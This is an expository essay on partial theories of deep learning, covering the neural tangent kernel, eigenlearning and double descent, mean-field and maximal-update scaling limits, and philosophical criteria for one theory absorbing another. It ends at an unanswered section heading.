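# Partial theories of deep learning and the prospects for a unified theory

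## What a theory of deep learning must explain, and what it means for one theory to absorb another

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer adjusts the numerical settings of a neural network until the network performs a task well on a set of examples. Current language models, image generators and speech recognisers all depend on it. Engineers found most of its methods by trial and error, and no accepted theory explains why they work as well as they do. The existing theories are partial. Each explains only some aspects of training or of performance on new data, or holds only under stated conditions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single theory is beginning to form from these partial theories, but many researchers do not share this view.

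### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It is usually written f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and θ is all the parameters. The function is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The units that compute these sums are called neurons, their outputs are called activations, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width.

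Training requires a dataset of examples, each pairing an input x with a desired output y. It also requires a loss L(θ), a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, and a rule for changing the parameters. The basic rule is gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, so every step moves the parameters slightly downhill. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Training starts from random values of θ and repeats the step many times, usually on a small random batch of the data. Engineers choose the learning rate, batch size, width and similar settings, which are called hyperparameters. A theory needs to explain the trained function f(x; θ*), where θ* denotes the parameter values at the end of training. The 2021 talk *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* presents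 this as the minimum goal of a theory.

Even a tiny case has some of the features that make this process hard to analyse. Take a network with two weights, f(x) = w₂w₁x, and one training example, x = 1 with y = 3. With squared error, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 3)². Infinitely many pairs of weights fit the example perfectly, because their product only has to be 3, and the starting point determines which pair gradient descent reaches. With small steps, a start at (0.5, 0.5) leads to about (1.73, 1.73), while a start at (0.1, 2) leads to about (1.27, 2.37). A start at exactly (0, 0) stays there, because the slope with respect to each weight is zero, even though the loss is 9.

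Engineers reduce training error in order to get low test error, which is the error on examples that played no part in training. A network generalises when it performs well on such examples. A network can have low training error but high test error because many networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have enough parameters to fit the training data in many different ways. In the two-weight case all the solutions compute the same function, 3x, but in larger networks they may compute different functions. Infinitely many polynomials of degree nine pass through the same five points and differ between them, sometimes greatly, and a network with millions of weights has far more freedom. The inductive bias of a learning method is its tendency to produce some of these functions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

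### Four questions

Classical learning theory was developed for simpler models. It concerned how large a sample a method needs before good performance on the sample implies good performance in general. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that deep learning shifts the emphasis, because representation, training dynamics and statistical selection now form one coupled system. A full theory of that system would answer four questions.

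A theory of deep learning must explain why training succeeds at all. The loss of a deep network is non-convex, so its surface has many valleys, plateaus and passes instead of a single bowl. Descent could easily stall far from any good solution, as it does at (0, 0) in the example above, but in practice it seldom does. According to the modern statistical view, optimisation is easy because the network has so many parameters. Simon and colleagues think this view captures something important but doesn't explain how this happens in an actual network.

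A theory must also explain generalisation. Networks that can memorise random labels still tend, when trained on real data, to learn functions that work on new examples. Most explanations appeal to an inductive bias towards simple functions, but researchers have defined "simple" precisely only in highly specific settings. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem rules out any single learning strategy that generalises on completely arbitrary data, so the success of networks must depend partly on structure that natural images, text and sound have in common.

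A theory should also account for features, the properties of the input that a network's hidden layers (those between input and output) come to represent, such as edges in a photograph. Researchers dispute the exact definition of feature learning, but they agree that it at least requires the hidden activations for a given input to change during training. Some of the most successful mathematics in the field describes networks that do not meet even this requirement.

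The remaining question concerns scale. Within a family of architectures, final test loss falls along a predictable curve as the network, dataset and amount of computation grow. No framework can yet predict from properties of the data and architecture how steep that curve will be across realistic settings.

Zhao divides the subject differently and begins with expressive capacity, meaning which functions a deep network can represent efficiently. Simon and colleagues regard it as already apparent that networks are expressive enough, which seems right for networks of current size. It is harder to explain how training selects a good function from the enormous range a network can represent.

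### A known rule and a missing theory

Researchers who train a network know its equation of motion exactly, because they wrote it. They can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value at every step, then change one setting and rerun the experiment. Few sciences offer comparable access to their subject. Simon and colleagues write that the obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, which interact nonlinearly, and the outcome depends in subtle ways on the hyperparameters. Anyone with access to the training data can read every example in it, but nobody has a compact description of natural text or natural images as a whole. This gap matters because the loss is a sum over the training examples, which makes the data part of the equation of motion. A researcher who has the full update rule therefore still lacks a usable description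 of one of its main terms.

Physicists have long faced a similar problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* describes. Robert Laughlin and David Pines pointed out in 2000 that the equations of ordinary quantum mechanics, perhaps the best candidate for a "theory of everything", have no exact solutions for more than about ten particles. In 1972, Philip Anderson had distinguished reductionism, the ability to reduce everything to simple fundamental laws, from constructionism, the ability to start from those laws and rebuild the world. He accepted reductionism but denied that it implies constructionism.

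Deep learning differs from Anderson's case in that we can always find the consequences of the update rule by running the computation, which simply means training the network. But a complete log of a training run shows only that the test error fell to, say, 4 per cent. We cannot tell from it why the error was 4 per cent rather than 40, or what it would be for a network twice as wide.

In a trivial sense, the update rule, the data and the initial weights together already contain every correct theory of deep learning, since all such theories describe their consequences. The missing unified theory would be more general than the partial theories and far simpler than a full list of weight updates.

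### What can become of a partial theory

Partial theories are simple because they make assumptions, and Zhao gives several examples of how this limits them. A theorem about very wide networks whose internal representations barely change during training may explain why training converges but not how networks learn features. A guarantee on test error may be valid but too loose to be informative. A scaling law may summarise measurements accurately without identifying their cause. A broader theory may absorb such a partial theory, leave it valid at its own level of description, correct it, or refute it.

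A broader theory absorbs, or subsumes, a partial one when researchers can derive the partial theory from it as a special case, limit or approximation, and can explain the conditions under which the derivation is valid. Newtonian mechanics is the standard example. In special relativity a body of mass m moving at speed v has momentum p = γmv, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) and c is the speed of light. Expanding γ in powers of v/c gives

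γ = 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …

At low speeds every term after the 1 becomes negligible, leaving Newton's formula p = mv. The same series gives the size of Newton's error, which is less than one part in a trillion for an airliner at 250 metres per second and half a per cent at a tenth of the speed of light. At three quarters of the speed of light, the true momentum exceeds Newton's value by 51 per cent.

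The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas through a constant R. Physicists derive it for an infinite number of particles, but it describes real, finite parcels of gas accurately, which is why Simon and colleagues cite it as a model for deep learning theory. Assuming infinitely many particles introduces little error, since a litre of air at room temperature holds some 2 × 10²² molecules. The derivation also assumes that the molecules exert no forces on one another, and this assumption can fail at high pressure or low temperature. The law fixes the ratio PV/nRT at exactly 1. For air at 300 kelvin, the measured ratio is 0.9999 at 1 bar and 1.32 at 500 bar. At 100 kelvin and 10 bar it is 0.045, because the air has turned to liquid. Statistical mechanics, the broader theory, accounts for the departures in the gas by adding correction terms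 for the forces within pairs, triples and larger groups of molecules. A theory of infinitely wide networks likewise rests on several idealisations, and its errors may come from one other than infinite width.

Some limits are less well behaved than these. In thermodynamics, certain quantities jump suddenly when a liquid boils. Statistical mechanics yields a true jump only for infinitely many molecules; for any finite number, the corresponding curve is continuous. The philosopher Robert Batterman treats such "singular" limits as failures of reduction. Jeremy Butterfield, John Norton and others reply that a large finite system already behaves approximately as the limit does. For practical purposes their reply is enough, provided someone checks how large the system must be for the approximation to hold.

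A new theory may also correct an old one, which is less tidy than absorbing it. Galileo's law assigns a falling body a constant acceleration. In Newton's theory the acceleration depends on the distance from the Earth's centre, so the two theories strictly contradict each other, and Newton's yields only an approximation to Galileo's law. Over a fall of 100 metres the acceleration changes by about 0.003 per cent, too little for Galileo to have noticed. In optics, Arnold Sommerfeld used Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism to modify Augustin-Jean Fresnel's older laws for the amplitudes of reflected and refracted light. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner based a general account on such cases in 1967. On his account, scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory from the new one. The corrected version must stay close to the original, predict more accurately, and show why the original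 was wrong and why it worked as well as it did.

A refuted theory leaves much less behind. Phlogiston was the substance that burning materials supposedly gave off, and caloric was the supposed fluid of heat. The oxygen theory of combustion and the energy theory of heat explained the same observations without these substances. There is no sharp boundary between this kind of replacement and a clean derivation. Endicott (1998), in *Collapse of the New Wave*, quotes the philosopher Paul Churchland's remark that reduction may be "smooth, or bumpy, or anywhere in between".

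A theory can also survive beside a more fundamental one because it describes the same system at another level. Biologists kept the concept of a cell after chemists worked out the structure of proteins. Simon and colleagues expect a similar division in deep learning. Their own programme, learning mechanics, aims at a physics-like theory of the training process, for which they set out seven desiderata. They compare mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the features and algorithms inside a trained network, to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and personality to psychology. Even if everything a higher-level theory describes consists of weights and updates, the theory survives because its concepts explain things that are difficult or impossible to explain in lower-level terms.

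### Three tests of absorption

Claims to have unified two theories need checking, because mathematical resemblance is cheap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one formal definition of reduction was loose enough to admit ad hoc mathematical links between theories with nothing to do with each other. Three tests separate absorption from resemblance:

1. Do the successful results of the old theory follow from the broader one?
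2. Can one work out from the broader theory when the old results fail?
3. Does the broader theory predict something new that experimenters then measure?

The first and third tests are close to the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's conditions for replacing a theory. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) says that a successor must explain its rival's previous success, predict facts that were improbable or even impossible under that rival, and have some of those predictions confirmed. The second test comes from Schaffner's demand for an explanation of why the old theory went wrong.

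Special relativity passes all three tests. The series for γ gives Newton's formula and its error at every speed. The theory also made a new prediction, that fast particles have more momentum than Newton's formula gives, which took decades to confirm. Electron experiments in the early twentieth century agreed with relativity but were too imprecise to exclude rival models of the electron. In 1940, a measurement on electrons at up to three quarters of the speed of light matched relativity to within 1 per cent and excluded the rival models.

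A theory can explain everything another theory explains without absorbing it. In 1956 John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed that one theory reduces another if it explains all the same observations with greater economy. The oxygen theory meets that standard with respect to phlogiston, but chemists do not therefore treat phlogiston theory as a sound approximation in some limited range of cases. Unless the old theory can be derived from the new one, the new theory's success does not justify continuing to use the old one. Similarly, a theory of deep learning that only matched another's predictions of test error would compete with it. To absorb it, the theory would have to yield the other's equations and the range of widths, learning rates or datasets over which they hold. Simon and colleagues accept a version of this requirement when they say that any complete theory must encompass the simplified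 networks that researchers can already solve.

A theory must also make new predictions, because otherwise it may only restate known results in new vocabulary. Researchers studying neural networks can be stricter on this point than Lakatos, who counted explaining already known facts as prediction. A theory with a few free choices is easy to fit to a known training curve, and new experiments on small networks are quick and inexpensive, so researchers have little excuse for testing a theory only against known curves.

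A theory can survive a failed test, however. Lakatos held that there is "no falsification before the emergence of a better theory", and that new theories usually have known counterexamples from the start. By that standard, a partial theory of deep learning with well-documented exceptions stays in use until another theory explains both its successes and its exceptions.

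## The neural tangent kernel: networks treated as linear in their parameters

One partial theory, which has well-documented exceptions, replaces the network with a model that is linear in its parameters, much as physicists simplify a pendulum by assuming small swings. Researchers can then write the whole course of training as a formula and predict the error on new data. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that this replacement becomes exact as the network's layers approach infinite width, if the weights are scaled with width in a particular way.

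### The linearised network and its kernel

Over a short enough distance, any smooth curve is nearly a straight line. The same holds for a network's output as a function of its parameters. Near the initial parameters θ₀, the first two terms of a Taylor expansion give the linearised network:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. Each entry is the rate at which the output for input x changes with one parameter. The linearised network is linear in θ but can still be a very complicated function of x. Training it amounts to linear regression with one fixed feature for each parameter of the original network.

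The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the dot product of two of these gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

A kernel measures the similarity between pairs of inputs. The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. If K is large for two photographs, a step that raises the output for one also raises it for the other.

Suppose the loss is ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and the steps are so small that training is effectively continuous, with time t equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The chain rule then gives

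df(x)/dt = − Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) show in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* that an equation of this form holds exactly for a real network, but with a K that depends on the current parameters and so changes during training. The approximation is to hold K fixed.

For n training examples, the values of K form an n × n matrix. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of errors across the examples, and each pattern shrinks independently of the others at a rate set by its eigenvalue λⱼ:

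eⱼ(t) = eⱼ(0) exp(−λⱼ t)

If two components have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, then at time 5 the first has fallen to 0.7 per cent of its starting value, while the second is still at 95 per cent. The second takes until time 500 to reach 0.7 per cent. Jacot and colleagues point out that this is a reason to stop training early, which reduces overfitting if the slow components are mostly noise.

If every eigenvalue is positive, every component of the error eventually disappears. Training then succeeds even though the loss of the original network is non-convex. Jacot and colleagues proved that the infinite-width kernel has this property when the inputs lie on a sphere and the nonlinearity is not a polynomial. If the output starts at zero, the trained function is

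f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input. This is kernel regression, a method that statisticians understood well before the recent success of deep learning.

### When a network stays close to its linearisation

The network with two weights from the previous section, f(x) = w₂w₁x, shows when the approximation fails. Its gradient is (w₂x, w₁x), so K(x, x′) = (w₁² + w₂²)xx′. Training on x = 1 and y = 3 from (0.5, 0.5) ends at about (1.73, 1.73), and K(1, 1) rises from 0.5 to 6. The linearised version ends at (3.25, 3.25), where the actual network would output 10.6 instead of 3. If training starts from (10, 0), it ends at about (10.004, 0.300), and K(1, 1) rises only from 100 to 100.2. The linearised version ends at almost the same point, (10, 0.3), because the large first weight makes the output so sensitive to the second that a small change in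 the weights is enough to fit the data.

Width can have a similar effect. If a network has one hidden layer of n neurons and its output is a sum over the neurons divided by √n, each weight has only a small influence. But there are so many weights that the output can change substantially when each moves by about 1/√n. With 10,000 neurons, a weight of typical size 1 moves by about 0.01. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers get wider, K approaches a fixed kernel that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, and that it stays there during training. Arora and colleagues proved that, with enough neurons, a finite trained network's prediction for a test input falls within any chosen tolerance of the kernel's.

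Researchers call this regime lazy, and they disagree about how much learning happens in it. The blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* claims that only the last layer's weights change noticeably. This conflicts with a remark by Jacot and colleagues that the change in each hidden activation shrinks with width but the combined effect of all the changes does not. One term of their limiting kernel comes from the lower layers. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) defines features so that they evolve even in the lazy regime.

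That definition doesn't change the predictions, because the kernel remains fixed. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that changes inside the network during training therefore don't affect how its outputs evolve, so the fixed kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning".

### Predicting test error

Theorists have a formula that predicts the average test error of kernel regression from the kernel, the data distribution and the target function. Peter Sollich derived an early version in 2001. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler derivation and a useful interpretation of the formula.

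Over a whole data distribution, a kernel has eigenfunctions φᵢ(x) with eigenvalues λᵢ, and any target function is a weighted sum of them, Σ vᵢφᵢ. The labels may also contain random noise of variance ε², and the regression may include a ridge δ, which is a penalty that discourages an exact fit. The *learnability* of an eigenfunction is the average fraction of it that the regression recovers from n examples:

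Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

The number κ is the same for every eigenfunction and solves n = Σ Lᵢ + δ/κ. Without a ridge, the learnabilities therefore add up to n, so each training example adds one unit to the total. Raising one eigenvalue can only increase the learnability of its own eigenfunction and reduce that of the others, so no kernel is good at learning every function. This result is sharper than Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem because it needs only one complete set of independent functions, rather than an average over all possible targets.

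The expected test error is

E = E₀ [Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + ε²], where E₀ = n / (n − Σ Lᵢ²)

The sum measures how much of the target the regression has missed. The factor E₀ measures overfitting and multiplies both the missed part and the noise.

The rule that learnabilities add up to n is a theorem, but the error formula relies on an unproved assumption that the kernel's features behave like independent Gaussian variables. Simon, Dickens and colleagues tested the formula on networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons, using synthetic data and pairs of classes from the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its predictions closely matched the measured errors. In one experiment the agreement remained good in networks only 20 neurons wide, which suggests that width alone does not determine where the theory fails.

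### Double descent and the preference for simple functions

In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the dataset or the model grows. The error formula accounts for the peak. Suppose that a kernel has exactly 100 nonzero eigenvalues, all equal, and that there is no ridge. Let the target's squared weights vᵢ² add up to 1 and the noise variance be 0.1. Below 100 examples, every learnability is n/100. Above 100, every learnability is 1. The formula then gives:

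| Training examples | Missed part of target | Overfitting factor E₀ | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.10 |
| 99 | 0.0001 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 0 | 11 | 1.10 |
| 200 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |

Near 100 examples, the regression has just enough freedom to fit every label, including its noise, and fitting the noise distorts the function everywhere else. More examples average the noise out. A ridge also helps. At exactly 100 examples, where the formula without a ridge gives an infinite error, a ridge of 10 reduces the error to 0.37. The peak appears only if the eigenvalues drop sharply near the nth, so kernels whose eigenvalues decline gradually may not show one.

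The eigenvalues also explain a bias towards simple functions. For fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before, the large eigenvalues tend to belong to smooth functions such as low-degree polynomials. Rapidly varying functions have small eigenvalues, so the network needs more training time and more examples to learn them. Within the lazy regime, the eigenvalues therefore define "simple" precisely, which most explanations of generalisation do not.

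In 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found that after a given number of training steps, a network's test error hardly depends on the size of its dataset, unless the dataset is so small that the network has already fitted it. Simon, Dickens and colleagues explain this with the same formulas by treating a short training time as a large ridge. While the ridge dominates κ, extra examples barely change the test error. Their kernel regression on MNIST produced curves very similar to those of a standard deep network on CIFAR-10, but because the datasets differ, this supports the explanation only qualitatively.

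### Kernels against trained networks

In 2019, Arora and colleagues found the first efficient algorithm for computing the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, the standard type of network for images. They compared such kernels with ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. The ordinary networks had 1,024 channels (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) per layer. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers left out common training aids such as data augmentation. Some designs used pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the last layer.

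| Layers | Network | Kernel | Network with pooling | Kernel with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.43 per cent accuracy, about ten percentage points above the previous record for a fixed kernel, while the corresponding network reached 82.92 per cent. Some shallow kernels did better than their networks, although the three-layer network without pooling never fully fitted its training data. Without pooling, depth improved the networks much more than the kernels. These results were encouraging for the theory because a kernel with no feature learning achieved most of the networks' accuracy.

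A comparison at a single dataset size can mislead, however, because the better method may change as the data grow. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) therefore measured how fast the error falls with more data. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic photographs, and compared it with the kernel of the same finite network at initialisation and with the infinite-width kernel. All three used the same optimiser and a scaling under which they would agree at infinite width.

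If test error is proportional to n^(−β), a larger exponent β means that error falls faster as the amount of data n grows. The measured exponent was 0.185 for the finite network's initial kernel, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.307 for the trained network. To halve their error, the finite kernel would need about 42 times as much data, the infinite-width kernel 26 times and the trained network 10 times. The network kept its advantage at widths from 16 to 1,024 channels, and with a learning rate three times larger or ten times smaller.

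Their test of width is even harder to reconcile with the theory. With 4,000 training examples, widening the network first reduced its test error, then increased it towards the kernel's error. These networks therefore do approach the infinite-width limit, but they work best well short of it. The kernel description requires a width much greater than the number of examples, whereas nearly all practical networks have far more examples than neurons per layer.

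Vyas and colleagues also found that the network's own kernel, which the theory treats as fixed, kept improving through most of training. Some theorists had tried to repair the theory by letting the kernel change while holding its higher-order counterparts constant. Vyas and colleagues found that these counterparts also change significantly, and that including them did not close the gap in performance. Correction terms do make the ideal gas law more accurate, but these did not repair the kernel theory. Vyas and colleagues do not claim that their results would hold for every dataset and architecture.

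### Targets with hidden structure

The learnability budget helps to explain why fixed kernels can need so much data. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, but the target depends on only one direction, through a quadratic function with its mean removed. The NTK of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant, meaning that it treats all directions alike, so it assigns the same eigenvalue to all 5,049 independent, purely quadratic patterns. These patterns are therefore equally learnable, and because their learnabilities sum to at most n, the number of examples, each is at most n/5,049. With 1,000 examples, the learnability L is at most 0.2. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that the error is at least (1 − L)² of the target's variance, which here is 64 per cent. For a purely cubic function, there are 171,600 such patterns, so the learnability is at most n/171,600.

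A network that can discover the relevant direction has a much easier task, because it only has to find the direction's 100 numbers and then fit a curve in one variable. According to Simon and colleagues, several groups have proved since 2022 that networks that learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods on targets of this type. The proofs assume Gaussian inputs and targets with a known kind of structure, so they don't establish how much of the advantage on natural images has the same cause.

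Parity is a more extreme case. The task is to decide whether a string of d bits contains an odd or even number of ones. For odd d, Simon, Dickens and colleagues show that any rotation-invariant kernel needs at least 2^(d−1)(1 − √E) examples to reach error E. For 21 bits and an error of 0.25, the minimum is 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs. Parity is also hard for many other common algorithms, so it is weaker evidence that kernels have a special defect.

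### Where the kernel description still works

The most promising application of the kernel theory to current systems is fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a narrower task. The pretrained weights take the place of θ₀ and may need to change very little. Malladi and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this idea with a single language model on 14 tasks with few examples each. When they phrased a task as a meaningful prompt, training often followed the kernel description, but on some tasks it did not.

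In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, and added a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights to keep training closer to the linear regime. On a test of grammatical judgement, the penalty reduced the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linearisation from 1.47 to 1.12, while accuracy stayed close to 80 per cent. On a test of sentiment in film reviews, the gap was 2.79 without a penalty, grew to 3.40 with a weak one, and fell below 2.79 only with a strong one. These experiments mainly show that fine-tuning can be made more nearly linear with little loss of accuracy, and they don't establish that ordinary fine-tuning is already linear.

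The kernel can also guide practical choices in larger models. Fine-tuning a language model normally sends gradients through the position of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, used the NTK to predict that later positions carry more of the useful training signal in models that read from left to right. In nearly all their tests, sending gradients through only some positions performed as well as or better than ordinary fine-tuning, and it cut total GPU memory use by up to 19 per cent.

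In the strictest version of their theory, the last position alone would be enough, but in practice these models needed between 100 and 500 positions. Kowsher and Chen also report that the average change in weights stayed below 0.011 when they fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B. This is only indirect evidence of laziness, since small changes across billions of weights can still alter the kernel.

Kernel regression also suggests an approach to data attribution, which means tracing a model's prediction back to particular training examples. A kernel regression prediction is a weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), with one term for each training example. An ordinary trained network's prediction doesn't split exactly in this way, so the sum is useful only to the extent that the linearisation is accurate. Simon and colleagues nevertheless list data attribution among the practical problems to which theory has already contributed.

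The most complete recent success concerns kernels themselves. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) predicts the test error of kernel regression on real image datasets, including ImageNet, without constructing the kernel matrix. The method needs only the kernel's formula, the covariance of the data and a decomposition of the target into polynomials. It approximates each polynomial's eigenvalue as a factor for its degree times the variances of the directions it uses, counting a direction again each time it is repeated. If two directions have variances 0.1 and 0.01, a linear function of the second and a quadratic function of the first both have eigenvalue 0.01, ignoring the degree factor.

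The method assumes that the data are roughly Gaussian, and it works better on complex photographs than on handwritten digits or tabular data. It fails when the kernel is too narrow compared with the spread of the data.

Karkada and colleagues then trained networks outside the lazy regime on the same kinds of polynomial. The networks learned the polynomials in the order that the kernel eigenvalues predicted, but the training time was proportional to 1/√λ, rather than 1/λ as with a fixed kernel. If two components had eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, a fixed kernel would take 100 times as long to learn the second as the first, while these networks would take about 10 times as long.

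## Infinite-width limits in which features are learned

The kernel in NTK theory stays fixed because of a choice of scaling, and infinitely wide networks can learn features under other scalings. The NTK limit divides the sum over a layer's n neurons by √n. In 2018, several groups studied networks with one hidden layer and divided the output by n instead. In this limit, the hidden neurons change substantially during training however wide the network is. Later work showed that both limits belong to one family, and led to a method for choosing a large model's learning rate by experimenting on a small one.

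### Dividing by the width or by its square root

Suppose a hidden layer has n linear neurons and the only input is x = 1. Neuron i has a random incoming weight wᵢ of typical size 1 and a random outgoing weight aᵢ of +1 or −1. Only the incoming weights change during training. If s is the divisor, the output is

f = (1/s) Σ aᵢwᵢ

Before training, most of the terms cancel, so the sum has a typical size of √n. Gradient descent's changes do not cancel, because every neuron moves in the direction that reduces the error. If each weight moves by δ, the sum changes by nδ, so raising the output by 1 requires δ = s/n.

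| Divisor | Width | Typical output before training | Movement of each weight | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √n | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| √n | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| n | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| n | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 |

The last column gives the learning rate that corrects an error of 1 in a single step. The rows with divisor √n show the lazy regime, in which each neuron of a wide network stays almost where it started. With divisor n, each neuron has so little influence on the output that it must move by about its own initial size to correct the error, which requires a learning rate that grows with the width.

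### The mean-field limit

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, wrote the network as an average over neurons:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ σ(x; θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the set of parameters belonging to neuron i. An average does not depend on which neuron has which parameters, so it is enough to follow their distribution, ρ. For squared error, each neuron moves downhill on the function

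Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ′)

V is low where a neuron's output correlates with the target, and U is high for two neurons with similar outputs. Neurons therefore tend to move towards useful settings and away from settings that many others already occupy. Physicists call this kind of description a mean-field theory, because each particle responds only to the average effect of all the others.

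Mei and colleagues proved that, if training uses each example only once, gradient descent on the actual network follows this equation as the width grows and the steps shrink. The approximation is good when the network has many more neurons than each neuron has parameters. This is a much weaker condition than the kernel theory's requirement that the width greatly exceed the number of examples. In one simulation, 800 neurons with 40 weights each learned to distinguish two clouds of points with the same centre but different spreads. The equation closely predicted the distribution of the neurons' weight sizes at successive stages of training.

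In this limit the loss is a convex function of ρ, but training can still fail because neurons can only move continuously through parameter space and cannot jump to a better region. However, Mei and colleagues proved that a version of gradient descent with added noise reaches the global minimum of a modified loss, in a number of steps that does not depend on the width.

### One family of scalings

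For a few years the mean-field theory covered only networks with one hidden layer. Dividing by n in every layer of a deeper network makes the initial weights so small that the function never changes. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, solved the problem by considering all the ways the scaling could depend on width. They wrote each layer's weight matrix as n^(−a) times a trainable matrix w, gave the entries of w an initial standard deviation of n^(−b), and set the learning rate to ηn^(−c). The exponents a and b can differ between layers.

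| Scaling | a (first, middle, last layers) | b (first, middle, last layers) | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with reduced learning rate | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 1 | ½ |
| NTK | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Mean-field (no middle layers) | 0, –, 1 | 0, –, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Maximal update (μP) | −½, 0, ½ | ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 0 |

The other exponents determine r. During training, the activations in the last hidden layer change by about n^(−r). At a width of 10,000, this is 0.01 for r = ½ and 1 for r = 0. Yang and Hu called the last scaling the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, because it lets every layer change as much as possible without any quantity growing without bound as the width increases.

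Different exponents can describe the same training process. Adding any number θ to every a, subtracting θ from every b and subtracting 2θ from c leaves the trained function unchanged. With θ = −½, the mean-field row becomes a = (−½, ½), b = (½, ½) and c = 0. These are the μP values for a network without middle layers, so the mean-field limit is μP with one hidden layer.

Yang and Hu then proved that in every stable, non-trivial scaling, either the features change (r = 0) or the output follows a fixed kernel (r > 0), but never both. A scaling is stable if activations and outputs stay bounded as the width grows, and non-trivial if the output changes during training. The theorem covers fully connected networks with certain smooth nonlinearities, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. The result can fail without a nonlinearity. In the linear network from the first example,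 the activations change substantially with divisor n, yet the output still follows a fixed kernel because only one linear layer is trained.

Under the theorem, common software's default scaling falls in the kernel class at infinite width, because it needs a learning rate proportional to 1/n to remain stable. The theorem also implies that the repairs to the NTK theory that let the kernel change through a series of higher-order terms do not describe any infinite-width limit in the family. A third consequence is that, in a kernel limit, pretraining a network has no advantage over starting from random weights when the network is later adapted to a new task with a new output layer. In *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), Yang and Littwin extended the result to Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. For Adam, the kernel class becomes a broader "operator"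 class, in which the output may respond nonlinearly to the errors.

The proofs use a technique called Tensor Programs. The theorist writes the whole computation, including every training step, as a series of matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. When the network is very wide, the entries of each activation vector behave like independent draws from a single distribution. A general theorem then lets the theorist calculate the distribution at each stage from those at earlier stages.

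Yang and Hu used this technique to calculate the μP limit for Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word, and for classifying handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks the limit outperformed the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they became wider. In the μP limit of Word2Vec, the vectors for US cities and states separated into two groups, while the NTK's were essentially random.

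### Has the family absorbed the older theories?

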